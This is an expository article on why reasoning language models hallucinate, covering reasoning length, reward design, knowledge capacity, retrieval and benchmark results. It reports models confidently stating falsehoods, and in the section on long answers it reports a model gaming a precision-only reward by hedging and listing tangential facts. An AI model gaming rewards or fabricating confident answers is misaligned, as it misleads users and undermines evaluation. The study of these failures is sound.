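In one example, a model asked which country administers Christmas Island correctly answers Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confuses the island with British territories and answers the United Kingdom. The chains of thought behind such reversals often contain phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Rechecking a calculation can expose a contradiction, but here the model can check its first answer only against other information it recalls, some of which is wrong.

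Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these losses with further training that compared a model's reasoned answers with its direct answers. Average accuracy over six tests rose modestly for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 27.6% to 29.6%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a version of the method that trained on randomly chosen questions did little better than ordinary reasoning.

### Errors over many steps

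A longer chain of thought also has more steps that could be wrong. If each of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, that chance is about 67% for 20 steps and less than 2% for 200.

This calculation explains why a system with a small error rate per step can fail often on long tasks, but it underestimates how often reasoning models succeed. They solve mathematical problems with chains of thought far longer than twenty steps, partly because later steps can correct earlier ones and some false steps don't affect the answer. If the model in the example corrected half of its errors, the effective success rate per step would be 99%, and twenty steps would succeed 82% of the time.

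The chance that further reasoning will correct an error depends on the kind of error. A wrong sum will often contradict another line of the calculation, but an invented date of birth can be caught this way only if the model has some other fact about the person's age. When nothing contradicts the error, the independence assumption fails because one mistake makes the next more likely, as in the snowballing experiments.

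### More reasoning after the first few hundred tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models at different reasoning lengths. They varied the length with the settings that many models offer users, and for some open models by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed.

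Wrong answers often became more common as models reasoned more. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings on SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. At the highest setting, GPT-5 answered about 24% of questions wrongly, roughly the same share as with no reasoning. It still answered about twice as many correctly as it did without reasoning, but a small amount of reasoning had already produced nearly all the benefit.

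The extra errors came mostly from questions that the models had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, these questions accounted for 95.0% of the new hallucinations on SimpleQA, and the other 5% replaced correct answers. The share is so high partly because SimpleQA is difficult, and a small model has few correct answers to lose. But it stayed above 85% on the two other tests Zhao and colleagues used.

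Longer reasoning can also make a model less willing to answer. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but its knowledge had barely improved. In 93.1% of the cases where a SimpleQA hallucination disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead.

The reasoning text suggests how additional reasoning turns a refusal into a false answer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guesses that a scientist received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentions his CV and a list of fellows on a website, neither of which it can consult, and later writes "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this with confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

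They also report that the wrong answer first appears 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence for the comparison with confirmation bias than it appears, because if the reasoning becomes eight times as long, an answer that appears after the same number of words will be at a much smaller percentage of the total. The wrong answer could even be appearing later in absolute terms. The repeated and increasingly confident restatements support the comparison better.

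Refusals at low reasoning settings don't always show good judgment. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined a question about the amount of a bond when it had 256 tokens for reasoning, because it ran out before it finished. With 512 tokens, it finished and confidently gave a wrong amount. The shorter limit prevented the error, but the model hadn't recognized that it didn't know the answer.

Using the extra computation for separate attempts had a different effect. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers from GPT-5 mini instead of a single answer, the rate of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points. On SimpleQA, about three quarters of the hallucinations this removed became refusals, and accuracy rose by only about one point.

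### What computation cannot supply

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the limited gains. A model that reasons without search produces its chain of thought from the question, its own parameters and some random choices. The chain of thought therefore can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model already had. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory.

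Let *m* be the number of equally likely answers to a question, and let *I* be the amount of information that the trained model contains about the correct one. Then

P(not correct) ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*.

For a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, *I* is 0 and *m* is about 365, so the model fails to give the right date at least 88% of the time, however long it reasons. This bound is loose, because a pure guess fails 99.7% of the time. The bound also counts refusals as failures, so it doesn't show how many of the failures are false dates.

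Despite this result, reasoning could still help a model recall facts it has stored, and GPT-5's results suggest that it often does. A few hundred tokens may be enough to recall the facts the model can retrieve. After that, the model is mostly working on questions it can't answer, and further reasoning affects only whether it attempts an answer.

### Rewards that make guessing worthwhile

The usual training of reasoning models helps explain why they guess. If a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing is better than declining to answer, as it is when models are graded on plain accuracy. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, where every training problem has an answer, but the habit can carry over to questions that the model should decline.

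*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) gives a more formal account. Li and Ng show that the variance of the training signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the model answers a training question correctly. This variance approaches zero as *p* does, so they are mistaken when they conclude that it is extremely high for small *p*. The variance divided by the square of the average signal does become large. It equals (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 when *p* is 1%. Training on hard questions is unstable in this relative sense, since the model gets no signal most of the time and a large one occasionally.

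They also prove that a model that always gives the same wrong answer can get stuck, because it never receives a reward that would move it towards the right one. But a model that always declines would get stuck for the same reason. The theorem explains how errors can survive training, and the comparison between 0.05 and 0 explains why training favours a guess over a refusal.

Experiments on unanswerable questions have had similar results. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reported that standard reinforcement training could cut models' refusal rate by more than 80% on math problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Jung and Gonen report that the developers of AbstentionBench, a test covering many kinds of unanswerable question, also found that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining.

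These results concern the effect of training a model to reason. They don't show that the trained model would abstain more if a user switched its reasoning off, and in the table above, Qwen3-8B abstained far more with reasoning on.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench tests only a model's ability to decline to answer, because every question presupposes or asks about something that isn't real. A program recombines parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discards any that appear in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. A language model then classifies each response by whether it abstains, and any that doesn't counts as a hallucination.

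The reasoning models generally did badly. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 invented a meaning for 67% of the nonexistent terms, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model without this training, did so for 11%. But the two models were trained in unrelated ways, and the worst result on the same question, 87%, came from Gemma 3 12B, which Jung and Gonen do not class as a reasoning model.

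All these models did better when asked directly whether the thing existed. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b wrongly accepted only 4% of the terms when asked this way, but it gave a place for 73% of them when asked where they came from. The model could evidently identify most of the names as doubtful, yet it still answered a question that presupposed they existed.

More reasoning reduced the problem. At medium effort, the rate fell from 73% to 44% for place questions about terms and from 55% to 31% for date questions. The same model gave many more wrong SimpleQA answers when it reasoned for longer, but Zhao and colleagues' figure for that is at high effort, and the two studies gave the model different instructions. The SimpleQA prompt told the model to answer only if sure, so it declined many questions at first, and longer reasoning could make it less cautious. PhantomBench only asked the question.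 The model often answered at first, and longer reasoning could reveal that it knew nothing about the name.

That explanation is plausible but untested. The PhantomBench figures also leave out responses that ran out of tokens before a final answer, which happened more often at the higher settings. If harder questions were more likely to run out, the improvement is smaller than it appears.

### Long answers and training for accuracy

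Tests that use short questions leave out much of what people ask assistants to write. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested models on six sets of requests for longer texts, such as biographies. A program split each response into separate claims and searched the web for support. Factual precision is the percentage of claims it found support for.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had an average precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. DeepSeek-R1 had 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. QwQ's answers were more detailed, with an average of 27 supported claims instead of 22, so some of its loss of precision came with extra information. But R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 as well as being less precise.

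Li and Ng got a similar result when they compared twelve models in six pairs, including V3 and R1. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and attributed most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. Those questions came from a test in which the model only chooses which of two answers is correct, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would invent an answer unprompted.

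Both studies compare models with different training. Switching reasoning off in R1 might not restore V3's precision, because the training could have changed how the model writes. Chen and colleagues suspect the problem comes from training that focuses on mathematics and programming and neglects factual accuracy.

Researchers tested whether a different training reward would improve factual accuracy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, which does not reason by default. They taught the model to write a chain of thought, then rewarded answers for the share of claims that were supported and for being better overall than the original model's answer. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the average number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

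The second part of the reward was necessary because precision alone is easy to exploit. In an early experiment, when asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, the model said it had few details and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final model reasons at length and is far more accurate than the one it started from, but the result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the reward changed at the same time. An automated checker produced both the reward and the final scores, though it used a different model for each.

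### When the answer is in front of the model

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) places models in small worlds where a program tracks the exact state, and counts any false claim about that world as a hallucination. The worlds are grids of rooms and objects, chess positions, and records of work at a computer terminal. The model has to work out what happened from what it reads, with little need for stored facts.

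In the grid worlds, reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5, which hallucinated on 4.8% of the questions both with reasoning off and at high effort. This average is low because the model rarely misread what it could see. On questions about the consequences of actions, such as which floor tiles a flood will have covered, the rate was 24.5% without reasoning and 24.7% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on these questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at its maximum reasoning setting. Liu and colleagues suggest a model that works through a sequence of events has more chances to make one up.

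With reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate on the chess questions fell from 48.3% to 0.3%. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether one piece can capture another, so without reasoning the model was doing little better than guessing. With reasoning, it could go through the squares and moves in order. Its accuracy on the terminal records also rose, from 86.4% to between 94.1% and 96.6%, depending on the setting.

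Models in these comparisons had 256 tokens for an answer and about 16,000 for reasoning, so with reasoning off they had little room to write out any steps. This gives reasoning an advantage beyond the setting itself and makes the results closer to a comparison between writing out steps and writing none.

Some terminal questions couldn't be answered from the record, and the correct response was to say so. On these questions, GPT-5.5 scored 80.8% without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. Liu and colleagues take the lower scores at several settings as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention. But there were just over 100 such questions, so the drop at medium effort amounts to about four answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better on them with reasoning than without.

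### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the questions require. Intermediate steps help with chess positions and with questions that combine known facts. They help less with a question about one obscure fact, where the gain depends on whether the model has stored that fact. Reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA but did not improve that of the two Qwen models, which is consistent with GPT-5, the larger model, having more stored facts to recover.

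Whether reasoning appears to increase or reduce hallucination can also depend on how hallucination is measured. On FRAMES, GPT-5 without reasoning got 14.6% of the questions right and 10.4% wrong, and declined 75%. With reasoning, it got 64.9% right and 15.4% wrong. Wrong answers rose by 5 percentage points as a share of all questions. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, which is how AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate, they nearly quadrupled, from 12% to 44%. But as a share of the answers the model gave, they fell by more than half, from 42% to 19%.

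The training recipe also matters, though researchers disagree about how. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that models hallucinate less after training first on worked examples and then by reinforcement, while models that received only one of the two tended to hallucinate more. But Li and Ng found increases even in models that had received both. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, lost 10 points of precision in Chen and colleagues' tests. Combining the two is evidently not enough to prevent an increase in hallucination if none of the rewards depend on factual accuracy.

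Finally, some tests let the model look up new information. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on 200 difficult research questions from a test called BrowseComp-Plus. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. The search tool let the model use the extra reasoning to find and compare documents instead of relying only on its own parameters.

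## Whether knowledge and reasoning compete, and whether search can replace stored knowledge

GPT-5 mini gained much more from extra reasoning when it had documents to reason about. That suggests letting the model do the reasoning while a search engine supplies the facts. How well this would work depends partly on how much storing facts detracts from a model's reasoning and reliability. A model has limited parameters and training text, and its developers have to balance answering more questions against making more errors. Each of these constraints could force a choice between a model that knows a lot and one that reasons well or rarely misleads.

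### How many facts fit in a model

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated how much knowledge models can store in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in 2024. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They generated these facts at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained, measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter.

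The invented birth dates had 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years, or 67,200 combinations. Specifying one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, which is about 8 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A whole biography takes roughly 50 bits. At the same rate, a model with 100 million parameters can store about 200 million bits, or slightly fewer than 4 million people's biographies.

By the same rule, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They estimate that these texts total 20.5 billion words, but they did not measure how much knowledge the words hold. Bojie Li, whose test of obscure facts showed recall rising with model size, cites a higher capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. He also cites a study that concluded that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a database linked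 to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters.

A model can store a lot of knowledge without needing much computation to run. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many groups of parameters, called experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Bojie Li found a similar pattern in 41 real mixture-of-experts models, where the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall and the number used for each token explained only 41%.

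Facts and reasoning skills both take up parameters, so in principle they compete for room. The competition does not seem severe, because models of a given size have become better at reasoning without recalling fewer facts. Bojie Li found that newer models of a given size recall about as many obscure facts as older ones. The same holds for SimpleQA, where scores at a fixed size rose by only 0.03 percentage points a month, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month.

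Recall therefore stayed flat while reasoning improved. The SimpleQA comparison covers only 10 models, and better training text could have hidden a small loss of facts. But there is no sign in the figures that the large gains in reasoning displaced much knowledge.

### Small models that reason well

A small model can be good at reasoning and very poor at recall. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, largely on synthetic text written to teach reasoning. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024), it scored 80.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-4o's 74.6%. On SimpleQA, it got 3.0% right, while GPT-4o got 39.4%. Part of that gap exists because Microsoft also trained Phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

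OpenAI's open models have the same weakness but lack the caution. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their results without web access, where the hallucination rate is the share of all questions the models answered wrongly.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 15.5% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
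| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

The smaller model declined only about 2% of the SimpleQA questions and answered more than 90% incorrectly. As with o4-mini, OpenAI attributes this to small models' lack of world knowledge. The PersonQA figures need some care because OpenAI's April 2025 system card reported the same accuracy for o4-mini but a hallucination rate of 48%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference in the later card.

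In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a model that did not reason, and described it as its largest model for chat. GPT-4.5 got 62.5% of SimpleQA questions right and 37.1% wrong. The reasoning model o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, got 15% right and 80.3% wrong. On a hard mathematics competition, however, o3-mini at its high setting solved 87.3% of the problems and GPT-4.5 solved 36.7%.

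Model size explains these results better than a trade-off between knowledge and reasoning, which is how many people interpreted them. o3-mini was also a much smaller model, and o1, which reasons too, showed three times as much knowledge. In Bojie Li's test, GPT-4.1, which does not reason, and o3, which does, both scored about 77%, only 0.3 percentage points apart. OpenAI released both in April 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how much of their pretraining they share, so this is not a controlled comparison, but training o3 to reason evidently left it with about as much accessible knowledge as GPT-4.1.

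### What limited training costs

By the two-bit rule, gpt-oss-20b can store about 40 billion bits, nearly three times what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate Wikipedia and the textbooks contain. Yet it answered only one in fifteen SimpleQA questions correctly. The number of parameters cannot fully explain a low score from a model like this.

The two-bit figure holds only if each fact appears about 1,000 times during training, though the wording can vary. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. Famous facts easily appear often enough. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through a large web collection might include the capital of the United States a million times. An obscure person's birthday may appear only once or twice.

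A model that knows one fact about a famous subject may not know others. Bojie Li compared models' answers about the names of institutions and landmarks with their answers about when these were founded or opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of the names right and 47% of the years. For those with five articles or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. A well-known bridge's name appears in every text about it, but few of those texts include the year it opened.

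Junk text in the training data can reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture with seven tokens of junk for every useful one. When the models still saw the useful facts 100 times, their capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20, but at 1,000 exposures it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, because the model learned which text contained the useful facts.

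Worked mathematics problems use up part of the training budget, although they are not junk and may not do the same damage. If a developer fixes the total amount of text and gives half of it to exercises, the average fact appears half as often as it would without them. Phi-4's poor recall is consistent with this. A developer with more money can avoid the trade-off by training for longer.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it does not reduce how often a model sees each fact during pretraining, but it could still make stored facts harder to retrieve. Bojie Li cites evidence that models lose some facts over successive stages of later training. The near-tie between GPT-4.1 and o3 suggests that such losses can be small.

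### Answering more or erring less

The choice between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes would remain even if storage were unlimited. A cautious developer has the model give only the answers it is most certain of. Lowering the required certainty adds correct answers but also wrong ones. If the model's more certain answers are more often correct, a growing share of the added answers will be wrong.

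*Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports results from training small models to abstain. Before training, Gemma-2-9b answered 44% of the questions correctly and 44% wrongly. After one kind of abstention training, it got 26.2% right and 12.8% wrong, and declined another 16.6% that it should have been able to answer. A second method, which taught the model to check its own answers, left more answers right (35.2%) but also more wrong (24.0%). If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the net scores are 0 for the original model, 13 for the first method and 11 for the second. Both methods improved the score under that penalty, but both also reduced the share of questions answered correctly.

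The same trade-off appears in leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original version of AA-Omniscience. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share answered wrongly, which rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score did not change. Fable 5 did better on this test for anyone harmed more by a wrong answer than helped by a right one.

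Caution can also distort measurements of knowledge. Bojie Li's test gives no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for errors. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on it, Opus 4.7 67.6% and Opus 4.8 61.9%. Estimating model size from these scores would give about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the falling scores mainly to more frequent refusals, and treats such size estimates as lower bounds.

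A better model can partly escape the trade-off by knowing more or by better judging which of its answers are right. In November 2025, Grok 4 got 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and about 39% wrong. Ten months later, Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Grok 4 and made fewer mistakes, getting 67% right and 24% wrong.

### The leading models in November 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced its original questions with a revised set in October 2026. In the 1 November 2026 copy of its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each of the three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

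Together, these measures determine the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of questions right and has a net score of 46, so it must get 68 − 46 = 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 32% that it answers wrongly, which is 22/32, or 69%. Rounding in the published figures could shift that rate by about four points either way.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are the net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the percentage right, then

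*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54,

which gives *c* ≈ 59 and about 5% wrong.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Right among clearly right or wrong answers | 76% | 93% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

(The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

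Gemini 4 Argon's net score is not among the top three, so it can't be above 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it must get fewer than half of the questions right and between 2% and 4% of them wrong.

Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who checks every answer and wants as many correct ones as possible. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

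Scores on the two versions of the test are not comparable because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 on the original version to 46 on the new one, but this is not evidence that the model improved.

Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the questions it has published with their scores on the questions it keeps private, and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. Memorizing the published questions therefore can't account for much of the ranking, even if some developers trained on them.

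### General ability, size and hallucination

Jackson and colleagues compared the original results with a general index of ability built from ten other tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience, because they gave so many wrong answers. The most reliable model also differed by subject. It was Claude 4.1 Opus in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences.

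Repeating this comparison with current scores would be partly circular. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that AA-Omniscience v1.1 is one of the nine tests in version 5.0 of the index, so a model that hallucinates less now gets a higher ability score for that reason alone. The 2025 comparison is older but gives clearer evidence that more capable models are not always more reliable.

Size predicts accuracy much better than it predicts hallucination. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) still found a strong relationship between size and accuracy among open models. But Jackson and colleagues had found that larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. They also found that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size or larger.

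As of 5 September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the results of Jackson and colleagues' original test, at 1%. Even with little stored knowledge, a model can reach that figure by declining to answer nearly every question it can't answer correctly. Such a model would be of little use alone, but it might work well with a search engine.

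### A small core with a search engine

In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed something close to this, which he called a "cognitive core". It would be a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It would run permanently on a person's own computer, use tools heavily and query larger models when necessary. In his example, the core would not store the date when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognize the name and could look up the date.

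The evidence on small models makes the proposal plausible. Models now need far fewer parameters to reason well, while the number needed to store obscure facts has not fallen much, so leaving out the facts saves the most space. Looking facts up also has advantages that storing more of them in the model cannot provide. A database can include yesterday's news, its owner can correct a mistake without retraining the model, and a reader can follow a citation to the source.

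Retrieval in its basic form has four steps:

1. A program divides a collection of documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. Many systems also match keywords.
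3. It adds the best few passages to the model's prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from them, usually with citations.

Newer systems let a reasoning model run the search itself. It writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This helps with questions that take several documents to answer, because the model can use a name it found in one document to look for the next.

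Retrieval works extremely well on simple questions. Models with search get near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, but its questions name their subject clearly and have published answers, which makes them the easiest case for a search engine.

### Where retrieval fails

The system can find the wrong document, often because people share a name. Bojie Li ran into this problem while building his test. Two computer scientists seemed to have about 45,000 citations each, because a library database had credited them with the work of people with the same name in other fields. His checks flagged 59 of 345 questions about researchers because another well-cited person shared the name. A model that looked up one of these researchers could copy a record accurately and still describe the wrong person.

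The model can also misread the right document, as in Cossio's Ebola vaccine example, or answer from stored knowledge instead, as in the Cape Town Olympics example.

Finally, the documents may be relevant but lack the answer. A page about a scientist's career may list her honours without their dates. The model should then decline or search again, but a page full of related facts can make a guess look better supported than it is. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., Google, 2024) reported that Gemma, a small open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, so the documents may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the model declined to answer much less often when it had documents.

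These failures compound. If a system finds the right passage 90% of the time and reads it correctly 95% of the time, it answers about 86% of questions correctly. The outcome for the other 14% depends on whether the model detects the problem.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the best-known test of such systems in professional use, is now mainly of historical interest. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

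One of the errors shows that a tool can find a genuine source and still get the law wrong. When asked about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, the LexisNexis tool gave the "undue burden" test from a real Supreme Court decision that the Court had overruled in 2022. The study also found a trade-off in coverage, since a Thomson Reuters tool with one of the lower hallucination rates gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

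Later models search better, but they still hallucinate on harder tests. *HalluHard* (2026) starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, and requires the model to cite sources. A program fetches those sources and checks whether they support the model's claims. The best system in the original results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Many of its errors were claims that the cited source did not support. The questions were chosen to be hard, and the figure is out of date as a measure of the best available system because Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

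Test designers still treat hallucination as an unsolved problem in late 2026. Artificial Analysis runs a set of 120 legal tasks in which the model receives the documents it needs. The current version gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

### How much knowledge a searcher needs

The main objection to a small core is that searching also requires knowledge. Jackson and colleagues call stored knowledge a prerequisite for using tools effectively, since a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can write a good query. They support this with an example chat in which a model with little stored knowledge did worse than one with more. A single example shows how this can happen but not how often it matters. A proper test would give the same search tool to models that reason equally well but know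 different amounts.

Knowledge also helps in judging search results. A lawyer who remembers that the Supreme Court overruled a decision will not rely on it, even if a search engine ranks it first. A model that knows roughly when a person lived can reject a page about somebody else with the same name. A model without such background can compare sources, but this fails when they all copy the same mistake.

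Most of this background is common knowledge, though, which takes few parameters to store. Bojie Li found that even small models did well on the easiest of his seven levels, and that size made the most difference on the middle ones. At two bits per parameter, a core with 4 billion parameters would have room for 8 billion bits, which is ample for the main facts of history, geography and law if the training text repeats them often enough. Karpathy also assumes that the core stores some common knowledge, since in his example it recognizes William the Conqueror's name.

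The objection is stronger in specialized fields. A search may fail because the model doesn't know that a precedent no longer holds or that a drug has two names, and such facts may be rare in general text. A developer can train the core on the field's basic literature or give it a better index, such as one that marks overruled cases. Both remedies put knowledge back into the system without requiring the model to store everything.

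A system also has to recognize when to search. Jackson and colleagues note that models which misjudge their own knowledge use tools unnecessarily and fail to use them when needed. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knows relatively little but hallucinates relatively rarely, may suit systems built around search.

If a system searched only when the model would otherwise decline or give a partial answer, the November figures imply that Fable 5.1 would search on about 10 of every 100 AA-Omniscience questions and give 22 wrong answers from memory without checking them. Gemini 4 Carbon would search on about 37 and give 5 unchecked wrong answers. Searching every time would avoid these unchecked answers but take more time and money, and the model would still have to detect when the documents it found did not answer the question.

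## The statistical argument that training produces hallucinations

Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but it doesn't explain why a model that lacks a fact states a falsehood. One common explanation is that the training text contains mistakes. Another is that a model that writes one word at a time can start a sentence it can't finish truthfully. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true and the model composed whole documents at once. They posted the argument in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

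According to this argument, a model that closely imitates its training text and never states a falsehood could also tell true statements from false ones. For some facts, the training text gives no basis for telling true from false, so a model that closely imitates the text will get some of those facts wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

The argument grew out of an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). The paper considers statements such as a claim that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a reasonable probability. But if a model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because far more combinations of person, food, place and day are false than true.

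No rule determines who ate what, so a model can know such a fact only if the fact was in its training text. Its errors therefore depend on how many of these facts are missing from that text. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate this from the training text alone.

Suppose a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of belonging to a new species. This is because any butterfly in the collection could have been the last one caught. It would then have been a new species only if the collection had no others of its kind, which is true of 5% of the butterflies. The next catch should be new about as often.

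The same reasoning applies to facts. If 20% of the training examples state a fact that appears nowhere else in the training text, then about 20% of new examples from the same source would state facts the model has never seen.

Kalai and Vempala used this to prove a lower limit on hallucination. In its simplest form, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 |*F*| / |*H*| − 7 / √*n*

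Here the hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from distributional calibration. *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and *n* is the number of training documents. |*F*| is the number of true statements of the relevant type, and |*H*| is the number of plausible false ones. For lunches, the last two terms are tiny when the training set is large. If half of the posts about lunches state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

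This theorem covers a model that generates text without a prompt and has no particular reason to say "I don't know". Later work by Kalai and colleagues also covers prompts and abstentions, and derives the result from a more general one about classification.

### Using a language model as a classifier

A hypothetical task is to mark each statement in a long, randomly ordered list as valid or not. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, and all of these are valid. The other half are drawn at random from all plausible errors.

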